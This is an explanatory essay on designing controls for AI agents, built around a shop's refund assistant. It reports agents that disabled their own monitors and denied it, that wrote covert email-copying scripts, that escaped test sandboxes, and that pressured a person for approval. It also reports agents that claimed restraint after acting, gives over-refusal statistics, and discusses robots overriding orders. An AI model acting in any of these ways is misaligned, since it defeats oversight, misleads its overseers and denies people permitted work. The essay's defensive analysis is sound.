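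### The reference monitor

Something has to enforce these permissions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on the problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The study assumes that one of the legitimate users is hostile and can run any program. Its answer is a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three requirements:

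1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs every time, without exceptions.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applies them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for essential functions such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Testers had broken into it several times.

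Weng and colleagues count almost 900,000 lines of code in the agent software Codex, so an operator who relies on all of it to contain the agent also can't check the whole mechanism. A payment service of a few hundred lines is much more practical to check in full.

Recent events at OpenAI show why the monitor must be out of the agent's reach. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent on an internal coding job in October switched off alerts meant for the company's security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat and took this as permission to turn off the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

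The agents' motive matters for training the next model, but the monitoring was flawed regardless. The agents could change something it depended on, so it was neither tamper-proof nor always running. This is harder to avoid with coding agents than with a refund assistant because changing software is their job, so their monitor has to run somewhere they have no permission to write.

### An assistant that can't pay

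The shop can now redesign its refund desk. The assistant keeps its access to the current order and its conversation with the customer, but in place of the payment tool it gets a form for requesting refunds. A separate payment service, which is an ordinary program, holds the only credential for the bank account. A refund of 350 euros goes like this:

1. The assistant files a request with the order number, the amount and a reason.
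2. The service looks up the order itself. It confirms that the order belongs to this customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refunds.
3. Refunds on the order would now total more than 200 euros, so the service sends the request to a supervisor, together with the order record, through a channel that the assistant can't use.
4. The supervisor approves the request under their own login, and the service records the approval.
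5. The service pays immediately and sends the customer a confirmation based on its own records.

Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of arrangement a *protected subsystem*. Other programs can reach its data only by calling the functions it offers. The arrangement also uses their principle of *separation of privilege*, under which an action needs two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. A large refund needs both a request and an approval, so deceiving one party isn't enough to release the money.

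Requiring a supervisor's approval adds little protection if the assistant can talk the supervisor into giving it. The assistant could also obtain approval with a false summary of the case if the supervisor saw only that summary. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a person for an approval. The supervisor therefore needs the order record from the service and enough time to read it.

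| Rule | Does it still depend on the assistant? | What it depends on now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1: no refund above 200 euros without a recorded approval | No | The service's running total for each order, and the security of the supervisor's login |
| R2: every approved refund is paid before the session closes | No | The service and the bank both working, and the service paying before the customer leaves |
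| R3: the reason given to the customer is true | Yes, except for the payment confirmation | The assistant, and whatever judge or list of reasons the shop uses |

R2 no longer depends on the assistant, but it covers only approved refunds, so the assistant can still turn away valid claims by never filing a request. The shop could close this gap by letting customers send requests directly to the payment service, but the supervisor would then receive all the weak claims that the assistant would have filtered out.

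Limiting what the assistant is able to do makes the least difference to R3. The shop could remove the assistant's ability to write to customers, but it wanted a language model in large part to explain decisions to them.

### Caps, holds and rollback

The redesigned assistant can still do some damage, because the service pays refunds of up to 200 euros at its request alone. A shop with 500 eligible orders could lose 100,000 euros this way in a day. A cap on the day's total of unapproved refunds limits the loss, whatever the assistant does. If the cap is $D$ and somebody notices the problem within $T$ days, the loss $L$ satisfies

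$$L \le D \times T.$$

With a cap of 3,000 euros and two days until discovery, the shop can't lose more than 6,000 euros.

The cap limits how much money goes to the wrong people, but it doesn't ensure that customers who are owed refunds get them. If honest customers are due 4,000 euros on a busy day after Christmas, 1,000 euros has to wait. Worse, fifteen false requests for 200 euros each use up the cap, and nobody else gets an automatic refund that day. Saltzer and Schroeder treat this kind of denial of service as a security violation in its own right.

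*Staging* means preparing an action and carrying it out later. The service could hold each unapproved refund for 24 hours before it tells the bank to transfer the money. Until then, the shop can cancel the refund without having to recover any money. During those 24 hours, the shop may also learn from the courier that the parcel did arrive, or receive a complaint from the real account holder. The gates in Ray's theory, by contrast, have to decide as soon as the agent proposes a call.

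A hold is useful only if a person or program checks the refunds during it. If 40 of 1,000 held refunds are wrong and a clerk examines a random 100, the clerk will find about four, and the other 36 or so will still go out, a day late. The checks also need to cover work that looks finished and harmless. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. A reviewer who finds such scripts before they run can delete them.

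Holding every refund would conflict with R2, because most sessions close well within 24 hours. The shop can avoid this by paying approved refunds immediately, as in the procedure above, and holding only the small ones that no person has examined.

*Rollback* restores an earlier state after an action has taken effect. If the assistant changes the delivery address on 50 orders by mistake, the shop can restore the old addresses from a backup. This also erases any correct changes made since the backup, unless the system logs each change separately. Rollback works only on what the shop controls, so it can't recall a parcel that has already left for the wrong address. It also can't undo a bank transfer, because getting the money back takes a second transfer, and the recipient may have spent it.

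Neither method helps much with R3, because a customer in a live chat won't wait a day for each reply, and the shop can't take back a false reason once the customer has read it.

### Budgets that stop the next call

Agents also cost money to run. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team running it had set no budget and found out from a $47,000 bill.

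Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract with seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

$I$ and $O$ specify the input and output, and $S$ lists the tools and skills the agent may use. $R$ limits resources such as tokens, tool calls and money, and $T$ sets the start time and maximum duration. $\Phi$ contains the criteria for success, and $\Psi$ lists the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. A monitor outside the agent measures consumption after each action and stops the run if consumption exceeds a limit.

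This stops the run whether or not the agent cooperates, but not at the exact limit. Token use is known only after a call to the model has finished, so the monitor can't prevent the call that goes over budget. It can only prevent the next one. Let $B$ be the budget and $m$ the most tokens that a single call can use. The last call may start just below the budget and use all $m$, so the guarantee is only that

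$$\text{total use} < B + m.$$

In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

An operator who needs a firm limit can set money aside before each call, so to speak. With $c$ for the tokens already used, the program starts a call only if

$$c + m \le B.$$

This works only if $m$ is known. The program can count the input tokens before sending them, and most model services accept a maximum length for the output. With a budget of 40,000 tokens and calls of up to 8,000, the program may have to stop the agent with almost 8,000 tokens unused, and a reply that reaches the maximum length may break off before it is complete. If several calls run at once, the program must reserve tokens for each one separately.

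The refund cap doesn't have this problem. Each request includes the refund amount, so the payment service can check it against the cap before paying.

Ye and Tan also tested whether budgets reduce the number of problems agents solve. One agent wrote programs for 70 coding problems while another tested them. Under a contract, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, compared with 34,606 without one. They solved 52.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 60.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The 50,000-token limit probably didn't cause the saving, because the average and variance that Ye and Tan report imply that no run under contract used more than about 30,000 tokens. The agents under contract had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and saw messages about their remaining budget, so the saving must have come from those measures or from the contract's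 other limits.

In another experiment, three agents shared a budget, and Ye and Tan found that the amounts the program allocated to them never exceeded the total in 50 runs. The program can add up these allocations in advance, but an agent can still use more than it was allocated, as did the one in this experiment that used 56,000 tokens.

The skill list $S$ needs a similar qualification. Ye and Tan write that an agent with a contract for data analysis can't call a payment service even if the service is technically accessible to it. In that case, only a check prevents the call, and that check has to meet Anderson's requirements.

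### Test environments that weren't closed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which a capability limit they relied on had failed or had never existed, although Weng and colleagues write that such a limit doesn't fail at all.

The agents in these cases were taking tests of their ability to attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards off. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test. The test environment, which OpenAI had called highly isolated, allowed only a narrow connection for installing software, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. The models also used publicly exposed login details for other services, so limiting the credentials an operator issues doesn't stop an agent from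 finding others.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems from an environment that an outside partner ran. The environment had internet access by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The instructions made things worse by telling the models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. A false statement about a limit can evidently do more harm than no statement, and Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.

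Ordinary agent software contains similar errors. Codewhale, a coding agent that Weng and colleagues examined, has a feature that runs code the model has written. The documentation describes the feature as sandboxed, but it has no sandbox.

Both companies tightened their limits afterwards. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and locked away the research prototype involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's further plans into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Anthropic paused its external security tests of unreleased models and moved risky internal tests to stronger isolation. It now requires outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to keep the keys to the model's interface outside that environment. It also built a classifier that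 detects apparent escape attempts, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Only some of these measures limit what an agent can do. Clearer instructions still rely on the agent to follow them, and the classifier has to judge the agent's behaviour and will sometimes miss things. Several layers are better than one if they fail for different reasons, as a sandbox and a classifier probably do. But only the sandbox works without anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour.

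Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape under supervision before the real test begins. This can find holes, but Anderson wrote in 1972 that if a "tiger team" tries to break into a computer system and fails, all one can say is that the system's security is unknown. None of the teams he knew of had failed. Repeated attempts by the same model also can't support a statistical bound on what a more capable successor will find.

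Critics quoted by Associated Press blame many of the incidents on the companies' security lapses. This explanation is most convincing where someone had left internet access on. But that mistake would have been harmless if the model had stopped when it noticed it had reached real systems, and Anthropic attributes its incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described this willingness in earlier reports on its models, but wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Limiting what an agent can do is most valuable when, as here, the operator has misjudged the agent.

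### Tight limits and useful work

A refund assistant would be safest with no tools, but it would also be useless. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) criticise sandboxes in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* for being too coarse and blocking legitimate work, for example when an operator bans all email to outsiders. Their system, FORGE, tracks which messages and documents may have influenced each action, so it can block only those outgoing emails that both untrusted text and confidential data have influenced.

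Finer limits require more trust in the environment. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the system intercepts every action, records every influence correctly and applies a policy that matches what the operator wants. Banning email altogether needs none of this tracking. An operator who can't verify a fine-grained system may do better with a crude limit that anyone can inspect, at least for actions that are rarely necessary.

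Tight limits can also lead agents to try to get around them. Anthropic tells its partners to confirm that each test has a permitted solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should still have enough authority to finish its job. If the refund assistant has to resolve complaints but can't file a request when the order system is down, it should have a legitimate alternative, such as passing the case to a person.

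The redesign moves the work of paying from the assistant to the payment service, which can also fail. The service may crash, the bank may reject a transfer, or the supervisor may be on holiday. A customer now goes unpaid if the service stops running, as happened under the old design if the assistant forgot the payment. This is still an improvement, because the shop can read the service's code, test it with a failed transfer and keep a second copy ready. The supervisor is harder to back up. If the assistant files 200 large requests a day, the shop needs enough people with time to judge them, or the approvals that R1 requires will be recorded without anyone having considered the requests.

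## What should the environment do when an agent refuses?

The redesigned refund desk still needs the assistant to file requests and write to customers, and the assistant may decline to do either. Bergstra and Burgess list four ways a promise can end: the agent keeps it, breaks it or withdraws it, or it goes out of date. An open refusal is a withdrawal and, unlike many broken promises, it leaves time to arrange something else.

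The shop should therefore be careful about penalising refusals. If it replaces models that refuse often but never checks for skipped work, it will end up with models that skip work without saying so.

### Four ways to leave work undone

Suppose a customer has returned a kettle that cost 90 euros and a coffee machine that cost 350, and is due a refund for both. The assistant should file a request for each, but it can fall short in four ways:

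| | What the assistant does | Its last message to the customer | Requests on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open refusal | Files nothing | It can't handle this claim | 0 of 2 |
| Partial completion | Files a request for the kettle only | The refund is in progress | 1 of 2 |
| Silent omission | Files nothing | Thanks for getting in touch | 0 of 2 |
| False claim of completion | Files nothing | It has requested both refunds | 0 of 2 |

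The program can recognise only the open refusal from the message. The other three messages could also end a successful session. The payment service's record shows that something went wrong in all three cases, but a refusal and an omission both leave the record empty, so the program needs to check the message and the record together.

Even an open refusal needs checking against the log of tool calls. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 tasks that an agent should not carry out, for example because the instructions contradicted each other or a necessary tool had failed. Agents openly declined or asked for clarification in 59.9 per cent of runs, held back without saying so in 17.8 per cent and went ahead in 19.7 per cent. In the remaining 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have held back. A judge that read only the final messages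 would have accepted all 115 as refusals. Comparing the messages with the log exposed 98 of them.

### What a receipt can show

A receipt is evidence that an act took place, and it should come from whatever carried out the act, not from the agent that asked for it. The gate that Zhang and colleagues built advanced a step only when it had such evidence. At the refund desk, the payment service can return a numbered receipt for each request, showing the order and the amount, and keep a copy.

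*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes receipts that expose an agent's false account of its own work. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the tools creates one signed receipt per call. The signature covers the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a digital fingerprint of the input and the output. The program then compares the agent's account with the receipts:

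- If the agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented a call.
- If a receipt exists but the agent never refers to it, the agent has left a call out of its account.
- If the agent reports five results and the receipt records three, the agent has changed the result.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) works at a finer scale by linking each claim an agent makes to the part of the tool record that supports it.

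Receipts alone don't expose a silent omission. A call the agent never made leaves no receipt, and the agent's account may contain no false statements. The program can detect the gap only if it has a list of what was due. The warehouse's record of returned items would serve as that list here, because the assistant doesn't write it.

An agent can make a false claim without intending to deceive. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent a new employee a welcome email saying the handbook was attached, although its tool call contained no attachment. Another agent told the user, without evidence, that a flight booking was complete and put both flights in a real calendar. The second error is worse because anyone who looks at the calendar will take the entries as confirmation.

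Sometimes a tool wrongly reports to an agent that a command succeeded. Many programs ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a set of files, but the software around an agent often gives them no way to receive an answer. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 such commands under this condition. Of these, 18 returned a success code without doing what was requested, and another 12 acted without the confirmation they would normally have asked for. An agent that trusts the success code will then unknowingly make a false claim.

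Yang and colleagues' remedy, also called Receipt, keeps the program's input open and tells the agent when the program is waiting for an answer. Across five models, this reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9. The models were the same in both conditions, so the reduction came from what the agents could observe. A shop that finds its assistant making false claims should check what its tools report before concluding that the model is at fault.

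### How agents signal a refusal

Engineers standardised refusal messages long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, published rules for communication between software agents. In the request protocol of FIPA (2002), an agent answers a request with "refuse" or "agree". If it agrees, it later reports either "failure" or that the action is done, with a result if there is one. According to the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols*, "failure" means that the agent tried the action and did not succeed. The standard also has "not-understood", for a message that the receiver couldn't interpret.

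It makes sense to repeat a request if the connection failed, or to reword it if the agent didn't understand, but repeating or rewording it may not help if the agent refused. The protocol has no message for an agent that agrees and then does nothing, so the requester also needs a deadline.

Language models make the distinction harder, because a refusal can come from the model or from software around it. Anthropic lists three forms in the current documentation for its Claude models:

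| Source of the refusal | What the program receives |
| --- | --- |
| A classifier that monitors the reply as the model writes it | A reply marked with the stop reason "refusal" |
| A check on the input | An error code |
| The model itself | Ordinary text |

A program that checks only for errors will miss the first form of refusal and treat it as a normal reply. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that the stop reason, a field that records why the reply ended, belongs to a successful response. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* adds that the reply includes no refusal message, so the customer may see half a sentence unless the program supplies an explanation. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to check the field on every response before deciding whether to use the reply, continue, retry or switch to another model.

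Refusals in ordinary text have no marker, and searching for typical opening phrases can overcount or undercount them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared such a search with the verdicts of two judge models on 7,664 prompts. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered, so the search put its refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, while the judges put it at 20.9 per cent. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational tone, and the search found a rate of 7.0 per cent, compared with the judges' 11.5 per cent.

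The shop can avoid some of this guesswork by giving the assistant a tool for declining. The tool would have fields for the order number, a reason from a short list (no approval, missing information, outside the assistant's role) and the steps already taken. The assistant may still decline in prose, so the program has to handle both.

The receiver also has to act on the signal, and another model may not. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that could refuse a question it couldn't answer instead of returning irrelevant passages. Three of the agents heeded the refusals, and the share of unanswerable questions they declined rose from 24 to 84 per cent on average. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. If one agent in the shop's system passes its refusals to another, the shop should have ordinary code decide what happens next.

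### How often agents refuse

Refusals are fairly rare on everyday requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open models on 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The models refused between 2.3 and 4.3 per cent of the prompts. Some of those refusals were probably right, since the collection may still contain harmful requests.

Rates are much higher on harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows how often four models wrote a refusal in Jordan's tests on three sets of harmless prompts:

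| Prompt set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

The low rates on XSTest show only that these models now handle that older set well, not that wrongful refusals have disappeared. The table also understates Opus 5's refusal rate, because a classifier stopped another 17.4 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before the model could answer. Over all 7,664 prompts, including harmful ones, the classifier accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. An operator who rewrote the assistant's instructions to reduce the classifier's refusals would be changing the wrong component.

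A model's reputation for caution in one field is a poor guide to how cautious it will be in another. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 92 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 42 per cent of the time, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, benign or otherwise. The figures for benign prompts come from only 12 prompts, each asked five times. A refund shop is unlikely to receive any like them, and is more likely to have trouble with a complaint about a kitchen knife that cut somebody.

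*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports wrongful refusal rates on agent tasks of under 1 per cent for six of seven open models and 15.7 per cent for the seventh. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents passed 81 per cent of the tasks they should complete but 59 per cent of those that called for restraint. They found a missing tool the easiest problem to recognise and conflicting evidence the hardest. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had already revealed it to the agent. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), failures to refuse harmful requests increased with the number of tool calls.

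### Trying again

The cheapest response to a refusal is to repeat the request. As with the repeated passes over unpaid refunds, this helps only if chance played a part. If the assistant refuses 20 per cent of the time, independently on each try, the probability that three tries all fail is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8 per cent. But the same 20 per cent could arise in another way. Perhaps the assistant refuses one request in five every time, because of something in the request. Three tries then fail in 20 per cent of cases, exactly as one does. A refusal rate measured on single attempts can't distinguish the two situations.

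Jordan distinguished them by giving each model every harmless prompt it had refused four more times. Only 2 to 15 per cent of these prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers. The figures are rough because the judges often disagreed about borderline replies, and the most permissive way of counting raises them to between 22 and 35 per cent. Even so, a first refusal was usually stable. If nine tenths of the assistant's refusals are stable, three tries still leave about 18 per cent of requests undone. One retry is reasonable, but a tenth retry would mostly waste money.

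Repeating a request can also overturn a correct refusal. Suppose the assistant correctly declines an unapproved claim 90 per cent of the time, independently on each try. The chance that it declines three times in a row is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, so a program that asks up to three times will get a yes in about 27 per cent of these cases. The program should check the reason for a refusal before it repeats the request.

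A retry after a validator's block raises a similar problem. Suppose half of the assistant's attempts at a reason are false, and the judge has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 5 per cent. On a single attempt, the chance that a false reason reaches the customer is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05.$$

The chance that any reason gets through, true or false, is

$$0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.525.$$

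If the program retries until something passes, it always delivers a reason in the end, and the chance that this reason is false is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.525} \approx 0.095.$$

Retrying therefore nearly doubles the share of customers who receive a false reason, from 5 to 9.5 per cent, even though the judge is no less accurate. With a single attempt, 47.5 per cent of customers receive no reason, and 9.5 per cent of the reasons sent are false. Retrying supplies the missing reasons, which are false at the same rate. With a limit of three attempts, 8.5 per cent of customers get a false reason, about 81 per cent get a true one and 11 per cent get none.

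This calculation assumes that every new attempt has an even chance of being true. Suppose instead that the assistant has misread the order in half of the cases and gives a false reason every time in those cases. A single attempt still delivers a false reason to 5 per cent of customers. If the judge's misses are independent, three attempts deliver one to 13.6 per cent, and retrying without a limit delivers one to 50 per cent, because a false reason eventually gets past the judge in every misread case. Two or three blocks in a row are evidence that the problem is the case, and the program should then stop asking the assistant.

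### Rephrasing and starting afresh

Rephrasing a refused request assumes that the wording, not the task, caused the refusal. That may well be true in the kitchen knife case, where "The customer's knife broke and cut her hand" could become "Item 7 arrived faulty", with the details in the order record. But the new wording may remove the fact that justified the refusal, or ask for something else. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time, but the original requests were not for explanations. A refund assistant might likewise refuse to file a claim and then explain the returns policy at length.

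Earlier refusals in the context can lead to new ones. After a classifier refusal, Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the message that triggered it, or to clear the conversation, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Models can show a similar tendency without a classifier. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* reports that when 20 examples of refusals came before an ordinary task, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8 per cent of the time, up from zero, while Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed. Clearing the conversation also deletes the agent's account of what it has done. The program should put the receipts into the new context, or the assistant may file the request for the kettle twice.

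### Passing the work on

Burgess recommends having more than one supplier, and the shop can send a refused request to another model. Anthropic lets developers send a refused request to another Claude model without the user seeing a refusal. This works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's reason for declining. If neither model has the order record, for example, both should refuse.

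Switching to another model also assumes that the refusal was wrong. The assistant was right to decline a claim for a parcel that never came back, and a program that tries one model after another will tend to settle on the least careful one. The shop should keep the reason for the first refusal and show it to whoever takes over. It should also record the switch so that its figures still include the refusal.

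Fixed code doesn't refuse in this sense, but it can do only what its programmer foresaw. When a return has a clear record, it can file the refund request itself. It can't accurately explain why the shop turned down a disputed claim, but it can send a message that is true in every such case, such as that a member of staff will look at the claim by tomorrow, provided that someone then does.

Handing the case to a person works only if someone with the knowledge and authority to decide has time for it. If the shop has 1,000 sessions a day and its assistant refuses as often as the models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, staff will receive between 23 and 43 cases a day. At 16 per cent, the highest refusal rate in the agent tests, they would receive about 160. Like the supervisor, the person deciding needs more than the assistant's summary, so the program should also hand over the receipts.

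### Undoing the first half of a task

An agent can stop partway through a task, after some of its actions have taken effect. Liu and colleagues gave agents contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight. Seven models cancelled the flight before detecting the contradiction. An open refusal at that point is honest but no longer harmless, because the traveller has lost the old seat and has no new one.

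Undoing the earlier steps is a form of rollback, so it works only on what the operator still controls. For example, the operator may be unable to restore a cancelled flight booking because the airline has already sold the seat.

The order of the steps matters more than the quality of the undo function. The program should have the assistant finish everything that might lead it to refuse, such as reading the order, checking for contradictions and finding the approval, before it takes the first irreversible step. Then, if it refuses, there is usually nothing to undo. For the flight, the assistant should find and hold the new seat before cancelling the old one.

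### Would perfect obedience be better?

An assistant that never refuses, which a shop may want after dealing with enough refusals, would also pay the claim of any customer who told it to ignore the rules. Even an assistant that obeys only the supervisor has a drawback, which Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Both want the same outcome. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot doesn't know the preferences and estimates them from the orders it receives. Write $o$ for the order, $a$ for what the robot does, and $R$ for how well an action serves the person. The robot's obedience $\mathcal{O}$ and its advantage over an obedient robot $\Delta$ are

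$$\mathcal{O} = P(a = o), \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(a) - R(o)].$$

If the robot always obeys, $a$ and $o$ are the same and $\Delta$ is zero, so it can do better than the orders only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one if it picks the action with the highest expected value, given all the orders so far. Following the order is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. It always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

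The refund desk can illustrate this. Suppose that 90 per cent of customers with a faulty kettle should get a replacement and the rest a refund, and that the supervisor clicks the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. The supervisor orders a refund. The chance that a replacement would have been right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

The assistant serves the supervisor better by sending a replacement. An assistant that replaces every kettle is right 90 per cent of the time, while an obedient one is right 80 per cent of the time. If the supervisor made mistakes only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that a replacement is right despite an order not to send one would fall to 0.32, and the assistant should obey.

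Now suppose the assistant believes that 90 per cent of customers should get a replacement, but the true figure is 50 per cent. It can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, so it still replaces every kettle and is right only half the time, while the obedient assistant is still right 80 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where the robot's model left out something the person cared about. The robot disobeyed too often, and sometimes the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model also included things the person didn't care about was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than the blindly obedient one. Including too many possible preferences in a robot's model is therefore safer than including too few.

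They also propose a test for a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders. With an adequate model, such a robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot therefore first follows every order for a trial period. For each one, it works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Overall, they advise aiming for robots that judge when to follow orders, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

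A language model doesn't calculate preferences in this way, and its training doesn't guarantee that its goals match the shop's, so the theorem doesn't justify the assistant overruling its supervisor. The analysis also leaves out a third option, stopping to ask. In the kettle example, the assistant could ask the supervisor to confirm the refund. If the supervisor chooses a refund again, and the second click is independent of the first, the chance that a refund is right rises from 31 to 64 per cent, and the assistant should pay it. Asking causes a short delay, which is much less harmful than the wrong decision.

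Developers' published rules for their models favour this kind of open disagreement. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to decline a task as a conscientious objector. But Claude should be open about declining, and it should not do something other than what the person asked or pass off deliberately weaker work as its best. The robot that quietly sends a replacement would break these rules even when it was right about the kettle.

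The refusals that researchers measure often have little to do with serving the person better. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In most cases they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't apply, but this rarely determined whether they helped. A refund assistant with the same habit might acknowledge that the shop forgot to send a return label, yet reject the claim because the label is missing.
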